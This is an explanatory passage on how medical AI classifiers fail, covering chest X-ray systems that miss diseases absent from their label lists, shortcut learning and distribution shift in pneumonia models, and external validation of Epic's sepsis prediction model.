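A chest X-ray often shows several problems at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. A classifier that had to pick one answer would leave something out, so most chest X-ray systems give each finding its own yes-or-no score. As a result, a patient with an unlisted condition may get no diagnosis rather than a wrong one, with the X-ray treated as normal.

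### Five low scores

The network still computes a raw score s for each finding, but it converts each score separately, with a function called the sigmoid:

Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid turns a raw score of 0 into a confidence of 50%. Unlike softmax, it doesn't require the confidences for all findings to sum to 100%, so they can all be high or all be low.

Suppose a system covers five findings, and a patient has pneumomediastinum, in which air leaks into the space between the lungs. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, give it as an example of a serious disease that is missing from the commonly used chest X-ray databases. With some invented raw scores, the output might look like this:

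| Finding | Raw score | Separate confidence | Softmax, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | −2.0 | 11.9% | 42.9% |
| Fluid around the lung | −2.5 | 7.6% | 26.0% |
| Enlarged heart | −3.0 | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Nodule | −3.5 | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | −4.0 | 1.8% | 5.8% |

With a threshold of 50%, all five answers are negative and correct. The mistake comes when a doctor or software then concludes from them that the chest is healthy. This is close to Reiter's original convention for databases, which treats anything without an entry as false.

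Separate scores also remove a warning sign. In a classifier that gives only one answer, a low top confidence can hint that nothing on the list fits. With separate scores, a healthy chest also produces five low scores, so a confidence threshold cannot distinguish this patient from a healthy person.

Some unlisted conditions raise the classifier's score for a listed finding because they resemble it. The film then gets the wrong label, but a radiologist will probably look at it. A condition that resembles nothing on the list is more dangerous.

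### Six diseases withheld from training

Shi and colleagues tested this by hiding some diseases from a network. They used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept the labels for consolidation, fluid around the lung, enlarged heart and "no disease", and withheld six others: fluid in the lungs, partly collapsed lung tissue, pneumothorax, lung lesions, fractures, and a category for other problems of the lung's lining.

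One network was trained on no X-rays showing any of the six diseases. Another was trained on those X-rays but without labels for the six diseases, and a control network was trained on all the X-rays with all the labels. The table gives each network's AUROC for separating "no disease" from "any disease" on a test set of 500 X-ray studies labelled by radiologists.

| Training data | Only withheld diseases | Only listed diseases | Both |
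|---|---|---|---|
| All films, all labels | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| All films, six labels removed | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Films of the six diseases removed | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.997 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that models tend to classify unseen diseases as "no disease", but their results support a milder claim. Given one healthy film and one showing only diseases withheld from training, the network still ranked the pair correctly about 94 times in 100. Its errors rose from 4.3 to 6.3 pairs in 100, a real increase, but the paper doesn't report how many diseased films the network would classify as "no disease" at any particular threshold.

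The result may also overstate how well the network handles diseases missing from its labels. Fluid in the lungs and consolidation both make the lung look whiter on an X-ray, so training on one partly prepares a network for the other. A broken rib looks like neither, but the paper pools the results for all six diseases.

The middle row is the most useful for developers. Keeping the films without naming their diseases worked as well as having every label, presumably because each film still counted as an example of "not healthy". A hospital with a few hundred films of rare diseases can therefore keep them all in the training set as abnormal, even if it has too few of each disease to train a separate output.

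The networks found listed diseases about equally well whether or not they had trained on the withheld ones. On a test set that contained both listed and withheld diseases, the network that had never seen the six withheld diseases had an AUROC of 0.909 for consolidation, 0.958 for fluid around the lung and 0.886 for enlarged heart. The control network had 0.910, 0.956 and 0.863. (The paper also gives overall figures of 0.861 and 0.851 as averages over the three diseases, which can't be right, since each is lower than all three individual figures.) So a patient with fluid around the lung and a broken rib will probably still get a positive result for the fluid, but that result won't indicate the broken rib.

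Finally, Shi and colleagues used 200 labelled studies to train simple classifiers to detect whether a film showed any of the six withheld diseases. The classifiers took their input from the three networks above and from a fourth, trained only to separate diseased films from healthy ones. Averaged over the four networks, the AUROC was 0.873 with features from the second-to-last layer, 0.860 with only the final outputs, and 0.851 with heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a network's output.

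This is a good result for 200 examples, but much of it may come from diseases that occur together. The network that had never seen the six diseases has final outputs only for the listed diseases and "no disease", yet those outputs predicted the withheld diseases almost as well as its internal features did, with an AUROC of about 0.85 compared with 0.87. A classifier can do that by learning that very sick patients tend to have several problems. The 200 examples also covered the same six diseases as the test, whereas Roy and colleagues tested their skin classifier on conditions absent from every stage of training.

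### Photographs that pass for lung disease

Ge and Wang (2021), in *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, ran about 360 experiments on skin, eye and chest images. They tested three types of unfamiliar image: medical images of the same kind that showed unlisted diseases, medical images of another kind, and ordinary photographs. Their classifiers chose a single label for each image, so the results apply only indirectly to systems that score each disease separately.

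They compared four methods. OpenMax, described earlier for Alzheimer's disease, moves probability to an "unknown" output. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities with a high temperature and slightly alters the image to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the confidences. Open long-tailed recognition (OLTR) compares an image's features with a stored centre for each class.

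The table shows the AUROC on chest X-rays, averaged over tests with four, six and eight unlisted diseases.

| Method | Unlisted chest diseases | Other medical images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| ODIN | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| OLTR | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

No method did much better than guessing on unlisted chest diseases. With the fewest unlisted conditions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.60 on chest films and from 0.68 to 0.85 on skin images. Ge and Wang suggest that this is because the chest labels came from radiology reports without further checking, and because lung disease can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, while many eye diseases are limited to one region.

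The results in the other two columns are stranger. An AUROC of 0.19 means that OpenMax usually rated an ordinary photograph as more familiar than a real chest X-ray. Ge and Wang suggest one possible explanation, that the network never learned to represent colour because colour doesn't help distinguish lung diseases. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier keeps only the features it needs to tell its own labels apart.

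OLTR performed best across the different kinds of image. Ge and Wang recommend it for medical use, partly because it was well calibrated on the skin and eye images and ran about eleven times faster than Monte Carlo dropout. But it was the worst of the four methods on unlisted chest diseases, which matter most to a radiologist. OpenMax gave the most consistent results on unlisted skin and eye diseases.

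Images that don't show a chest are the easier problem to fix. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) tested CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on images of other body parts and everyday objects. Without an added detector, CheXnet rejected none of them. A version trained with examples of such images separated them from chest X-rays almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.999. However, this training won't help the classifier recognise a rare lung disease.

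### COVID-19 as an unlisted disease

COVID-19 created a natural test of how chest X-ray classifiers handle a disease missing from their labels. No classifier trained before 2020 had a label for COVID-19, and hospitals soon had thousands of X-rays from people with the disease.

In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) built a network that outputs only how likely an X-ray is to be abnormal. They trained it on 250,066 X-rays taken in five Indian cities between 2010 and January 2018. They also excluded all known tuberculosis cases, which made tuberculosis a second unlisted disease.

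The network did well on tuberculosis, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97 in two collections. For COVID-19, its AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.65 on patients from two Chicago hospitals in March 2020. At a threshold meant to miss few cases, it flagged 97% of the COVID-19 patients at the first hospital and 91% at the second, but also at least 90% of all patients at each. At a strict threshold, it flagged only 23% and 17% of the COVID-19 patients.

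These figures understate the network's performance, because it classified films as normal or abnormal but was scored on whether the patient had the virus. Many people with COVID-19 have a normal X-ray, and at least a quarter of the patients without the virus had some other abnormality. When Nabulsi and colleagues scored the network on finding abnormal films, its AUROC was 0.86 at both hospitals. Radiologists reading the same films flagged 55% and 53% of the COVID-19 patients at the two hospitals.

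The thresholds are a weaker part of the test. Nabulsi and colleagues set them with 200 films from the first Chicago hospital. In the first weeks of a new disease, a hospital has no such collection and has to use its existing threshold.

Two Korean studies tested a commercial detector made by Lunit. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* (2019) describes training it to find lung cancer, active tuberculosis, pneumonia and pneumothorax. In *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran it on X-rays from 80 people with COVID-19. It flagged 71.3% of them, and 80.6% of the 67 whose CT scans showed pneumonia. Five chest radiologists flagged an average of 64.5% and 74.6% of these groups. But the detector also raised more false alarms, flagging almost half of the 92 people without the virus, compared with about 36% for the radiologists.

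Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, reported a much higher sensitivity for the same detector, which found 95.6% of 182 cases of COVID-19 pneumonia. About half of these patients had no CT scan, so radiologists decided from the X-ray whether they had pneumonia, and a pneumonia too faint to see on the X-ray could not count as a miss. But sensitivity was 93.5% even among patients with CT-confirmed pneumonia. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contained more of the severely ill, whose pneumonia is easier to see.

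Detectors built before the pandemic often caught COVID-19 because it causes hazy patches in the lungs, as other kinds of pneumonia do. Pneumonia was on Lunit's list. Nabulsi and colleagues say that they tested unseen diseases rather than unseen imaging features. Results on COVID-19 and tuberculosis are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would catch a disease that looks like nothing in its training data.

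A classifier can also miss a disease because the X-ray does not show it. One patient without COVID-19 in the study by Hwang and colleagues had a fever and was short of breath. The detector gave the X-ray an abnormality score of 13%, just under its threshold of 15%. Hwang and colleagues counted this as a correct negative because the patient did not have pneumonia. A CT scan showed a blood clot in an artery of the right lung, which was the likely cause of the symptoms. A longer list of X-ray findings would not have helped, since the X-ray showed no sign of the clot.

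### Films that no radiologist reads

A false "normal" does less harm if a radiologist still reads the film. Some companies now want to remove that step for films their software classifies as normal with high confidence. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that Oxipit received the first European CE mark for such a product, while British radiation rules still require a human to sign every report.

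In the largest British test, described in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial system Annalise CXR for a year at five NHS hospital sites without letting its output affect care. The system labelled 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Experts reviewed the films on which the system and the radiologists' reports disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or overlapped by other structures.

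Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 films. Among the films the system cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, which is the more relevant figure for a patient whose film is cleared. The choice of denominator also matters in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), which tested films requested by GPs. The system in that study cleared 20% of films, and the paper reports that 0.77% of all films (36) were wrongly cleared. That is nearly 4% of the cleared films, although the auditing radiologists judged none of the missed abnormalities clinically significant.

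Storey and colleagues could also count only the misses that appeared in a radiologist's report. If the software and the radiologist both miss an unlisted disease, a silent trial records the two as agreeing. Radiologists do miss abnormalities. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a retrospective study in which Oxipit's ChestLink caught 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films (99.1%), while the original reports caught 72.3%.

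*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such systems, only two of them prospective. The table uses the review's counts for five of the studies. The Danish row is the ChestLink study.

| Setting | Abnormal films | Share of them missed | Films cleared | Share of them abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in India | 3,033 | 33.3% | 1,010,825 | 0.1% |
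| Visa screening in the Emirates | 19,632 | 3.8% | 936,252 | 0.1% |
| Dutch hospitals | 225 | 8.0% | 885 | 2.0% |
| Singapore hospital (prospective) | 12,711 | 2.4% | 5,989 | 5.0% |
| Danish hospitals | 1,100 | 0.9% | 130 | 7.7% |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal films, but only one in a thousand of the films it cleared was abnormal, because almost everyone screened was healthy. ChestLink missed fewer than one in 100 abnormal films, but abnormal films made up a much larger share of the few it cleared. A hospital needs to know both the share of abnormal films a system misses and the share of cleared films that are abnormal, because a company could truthfully advertise either figure alone.

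Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical use. Their strongest evidence is their own prospective study of 575,549 screening films in Russia, which reported a sensitivity of 99.9%. But their counts include no false alarms among the 260,058 flagged films. If that were right, 45% of the people screened would have had abnormal films, while the usual range given in the review is 1% to 20%. The study seems to have counted every flagged film as truly abnormal, which would inflate the sensitivity. Their finding that 290 of the 315,491 cleared films were abnormal is more believable.

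Once radiologists stop reading the films the software clears, hospitals lose their usual way of finding errors. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample. A 5% sample of a year's cleared films would be about 620 films and, at the miss rate in the British trial, would contain one or two of the 31 significant misses. Radiologists could detect a disastrous failure from a sample that size, but they would see too few misses to notice that the software keeps missing one rare disease.

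### Does a longer list help?

If missing labels cause false normals, adding labels should reduce them. In *Using AI to identify unremarkable chest radiographs for automatic reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that can detect up to 124 findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. The developer classes 39 of these findings as unremarkable and the other 85 as remarkable. The researchers adapted the tool to give each film one overall probability of being remarkable, and ran it on films from 1,961 patients, 1,231 of whom had remarkable films.

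When set to catch at least 98% of the remarkable films, the tool could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones. Its critical miss rate was at most 1.1% at sensitivities of 95.4% or above. But when the researchers set it to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of remarkable films, compared with 1.1% for the reports, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*. Even with a long list, the tool made more serious mistakes than the radiologists when both made about the same number.

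A longer list lets a system detect some diseases it would otherwise miss. A system with an output for pneumomediastinum, trained on enough films, could detect it in the patient from the first example. But each new output adds false alarms. If every output wrongly fires on 1% of healthy films, and the errors are independent, a system with five findings flags about 5% of healthy people and one with 85 flags about 57%. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Developers can raise the thresholds, but the system then misses more disease. In the British trial, the specificity of Annalise CXR was only 35%.

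The evidence also doesn't suggest that missing labels cause most of the misses. Storey and colleagues mostly found lesions that were hard to see, and no list written in 2019 could have included COVID-19.

Training on a wide variety of abnormal films seems more promising than labeling more diseases. In *CheXseen*, a network trained on films that included diseases it had no labels for did as well as the one trained with every label. Nabulsi and colleagues report that their network, which has no list of diseases, outperformed radiologists on abnormal films whose problem was outside the predefined findings or hard to classify. A general "abnormal" output doesn't identify the problem, but it can flag the film for review by someone who might.

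Newer products are also moving away from fixed lists. In June 2026, the FDA granted breakthrough device designation to an Aidoc system that drafts report text from chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This designation speeds up review but is not an approval. In September, the FDA cleared software built on a foundation model (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026), although that product still detects and locates particular kinds of abnormality.

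A model that writes free-text reports can in principle describe anything that appeared in its training reports, including conditions too rare to have their own output in a classifier. But a draft that leaves out a disease also reads as normal. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI-written reports were acceptable. The AI reports were more sensitive than radiologists' reports for abnormalities that needed referral, but less specific. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace their own.

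## Pneumonia and sepsis models moved to new hospitals

Most chest X-ray classifiers have pneumonia on their label list, and a sepsis model predicts only sepsis. These models can still fail at a new hospital because of distribution shift. In these failures, the correct label is on the list, but the model often assigns it to the wrong patients.

### Three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

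Some of this gap reflects differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff take to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, a film counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia on films that the networks had not seen in training.

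| Trained on | NIH films | Mount Sinai films | Both together | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network lost 8.5 points when it moved to NIH, but the move probably caused less than half of that loss. Even the network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 on those films, so they were harder to classify or had noisier labels. The move mattered more for the NIH network, which scored 0.695 on Mount Sinai's films, compared with 0.802 for the local network. Neither network did clearly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

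The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixture, surprisingly higher than on either hospital's films alone. The AUROC measures how often a random film with pneumonia scores higher than a random film without it. In the mixture, about 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. So in roughly 73% of pairs, the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and knowing the hospitals is enough to rank them correctly.

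Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. Its AUROC of 0.861 matched that of the network trained at Mount Sinai. Within each hospital, the network trained on both hospitals' data was about as accurate as the one trained only on that hospital's data, so most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored best of the three networks in Indiana, where pooling the data may have helped, but its AUROC of 0.931 alone would have led a buyer to expect far too much.

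### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Zech and colleagues tested whether the shortcut was available by training a network to identify the hospital system from the film. It was right for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films.

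One clue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right, since hospitals use different ones. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, the model could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average. They suggest that differences in image processing or file compression leave traces across the whole film.

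They then tested whether networks use such clues to predict pneumonia. They built five training collections, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
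| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the best evidence in the paper, because the overall number of cases stayed the same. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on new films from the same two hospitals, and the further its score fell in Indiana. When the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network scored almost the same in Indiana as on their own new films. The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 9 points either way, so they are a less reliable measure of how much the shortcut harmed the network's ability to recognise pneumonia itself.

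Training a model on a hospital's own films does not by itself prevent the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in machines only after looking through the images by hand.

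Some shortcuts would survive external validation. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or air around the lung, by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH chest X-rays labelled with the condition show one. A network that detects the tube would do well in any hospital that treats the condition this way. But it could miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

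### When the disease becomes rarer

A model can also become less useful even if its error rates among sick and healthy patients stay the same. Suppose a pneumonia model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

| | 20% have pneumonia | 2% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
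| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Negative results that are right | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value. Writing p for the share of patients who have the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The second hospital has far fewer sick patients to find and slightly more healthy ones to misclassify, so false alarms outnumber true positives by more than five to one. The AUROC would not change, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

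Zech and colleagues reported that, at a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, 48.2% of the Mount Sinai network's positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% were correct at NIH. NIH's lower rate of pneumonia would have reduced the figure to about 2.0% even if the network's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The network's poorer performance on NIH films accounts only for the remaining drop from about 2.0% to 1.4%.

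### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose electronic record software many American hospitals use, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model updates the score every 15 minutes using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

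In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, which works out at one for every 38 patients with an alert. (Some news reports describe the 183 as 7% of the patients whom doctors missed, but they are 7% of all the patients with sepsis.)

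Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

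The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The point about tuning is fairer, since the Michigan test did not measure how well the model would have worked after being tuned to local patients.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on hospital billing codes. Wong told MedCity News (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021) that it had therefore learned which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis, rather than which patients develop it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and said the two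 sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. So even when a condition is on a model's label list, the hospital using the model can define it differently.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. Cancer and other illnesses can produce the same abnormal readings as sepsis. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the 2021 test, described a man with a rapidly worsening lung disease who set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day because he was breathless and his heart was racing.

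### Predicting what doctors already suspect

The first version also had a shortcut much like the chest tube. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they suspect an infection. A model can score well by raising its estimate after the doctor has started treatment, when the warning is of little use.

A 2024 study tested this by giving the model only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received treatments or medical tests. Its accuracy was then no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Ordinary external validation could easily miss this failure, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

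Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had all done this local training. To compare the sites, they chose a cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

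| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

At every site, the revised model did better than the original, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It still did better when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

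But a hospital could not safely copy another's alert settings. A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at any of the other three. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may have recognised many of them on arrival without the model.

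*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, storing its scores without showing them to staff. Over 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.89 with the definition of sepsis used to train it, 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports, and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. Changing the definition therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 spread between Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

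The sepsis model's AUROC of 0.89 depends partly on combining groups with very different rates of disease, as the pneumonia network's 0.931 did. About 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those had sepsis. Among those admitted, 10% had it, and the AUROC was 0.75. Identifying patients who are ill enough to admit is a legitimate part of recognising sepsis, but a doctor on a ward already knows that the patients are ill, so 0.75 is closer to what the model can add there.

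### How often do researchers test elsewhere?

In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for machine learning papers from 2010 to 2023. Only 239 papers (3.7%) reported external validation, meaning a test on outside patients, and 232 of those came from the last five years.

The 3.7% is a rough estimate because it comes from searching titles, abstracts and keywords for phrases such as "external validation", not from reading the papers. The search would miss a paper that tested its model at a second hospital but described this in other words, and it might count one that only called for such tests. The true share could well be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for external validation to be routine.

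Classifiers often perform worse when researchers test them on new data. In 2022, one group trained networks on ISIC's 2019 training images and tested them on 26,591 images from another collection. The networks misclassified 31.1% of the melanomas, whether the tumours were thick or thin. The median algorithm in ISIC's own contest did about as poorly, missing 35%. In a second simulation, the networks sorted lesions into suspicious and harmless. They caught 99.7% of the suspicious ones, but only by flagging 92.7% of all lesions, which would save a clinic almost no work.

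News of such failures needs checking against the original research. Yesil (2026), in *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test*, describes a November report based on a paper in *Scientific Reports*. The paper's model predicts which children with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* will develop liver injury. The researchers already knew that all 1,321 children had pneumonia, so this is not a new version of the chest X-ray problem, although the report sounds like one.

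The model's AUROC was 0.914 on its training data, 0.829 on other children from the same dataset and 0.755 on 640 children at a second hospital in Nanjing. The last two figures are the fair comparison, because models nearly always do better on the cases they learned from. Only 55 of the 1,321 children had liver injury. If the rate was similar at both hospitals, the second had about 27 of these cases, so chance could explain much of the drop from 0.829 to 0.755.

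Some models do transfer. Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi*, trained a model at nine primary care centres and reached an AUROC of 0.87 at two others, better than existing risk scores. The two groups of children were similar in age and in how often they were hospitalised (14.3% and 12.1%). The model ranked the children well, but its risk estimates were off by 16 percentage points on average, too much for a nurse to take them literally.

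### Disease mix or skin tone?

A new clinic usually differs from the old one in several ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. For example, darker-skinned patients may also have different diseases from the patients in a skin classifier's training images. Many researchers attribute the classifiers' poor results on these patients to the shortage of dark skin in those images. Rikhye and colleagues found in 2025 that a teledermatology system's errors were more closely associated with the type of skin condition than with patients' demographics.

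Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, used public images to try to separate the effect of disease type from that of skin tone. They took a network trained to classify skin cancers and other growths, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a simple classifier on those features for each test. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the familiar growths but 0.21 on a collection dominated by conditions such as eczema and infections, compared with 0.14 for guessing among the seven categories. On another collection, which had similar diagnoses across skin tones, accuracy differed by 0.14 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. For three other networks, the gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 and did not consistently favour lighter skin.

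The experiment supports looking at the disease mix first, but it doesn't measure how much more the mix matters than skin tone. The skin tone test had two possible answers (benign or malignant) and the disease test had seven, so a loss of 0.14 on the first is not comparable with a loss of 0.41 on the second. The disease test also replaced magnified images with ordinary photographs. With only 55 to 77 test images per skin tone group, the cancer network's true gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.28.

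A clinic whose patients mostly have eczema and fungal infections needs pictures of those conditions on its own patients' skin tones, and would gain little from more pictures of melanoma on dark skin.

### Why an "unknown" output would not have helped

An "unknown" output addresses the chance that a patient's condition is not on the list, which is close to zero for a patient with pneumonia at NIH. The error is in the other factor of Hsu and colleagues' formula, the probability of each listed condition, which the network learned from patients at Mount Sinai. Abstaining would only withhold an answer that the system should be able to give.

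A detector of unfamiliar images would not fix this either. It might flag every patient at the new hospital, which could reveal a changed scanner but not which patients' results are wrong. If only the rate of disease has changed, each film looks like those in the training data, so checking films one at a time would not reveal the drop from 69% to 16%.

The man with lung disease who kept setting off sepsis alerts is an exception, because "ill, but probably not with sepsis" would have been a better answer for him. That answer would not have helped with the 1,709 sepsis cases the model missed.

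### Adjusting a model to its new hospital

The first step is to test the model on local patients, preferably without showing clinicians its output, as Dutta and colleagues did. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way takes roughly 140 people with the disease. That means testing about 700 consecutive patients if the prevalence is 20%, or about 7,000 if it is 2%.

If the disease looks the same as before and only its frequency has changed, recalibration is simple. The hospital converts the model's confidence into odds and multiplies:

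New odds = old odds × (local odds of disease ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

A confidence of 69% corresponds to odds of 2.25. When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, those odds are multiplied by 0.082, giving 0.18, or a confidence of 16%. This correction agrees with the table of 1,000 patients and needs only the local rate of disease. But it doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it can't improve an AUROC of 0.63.

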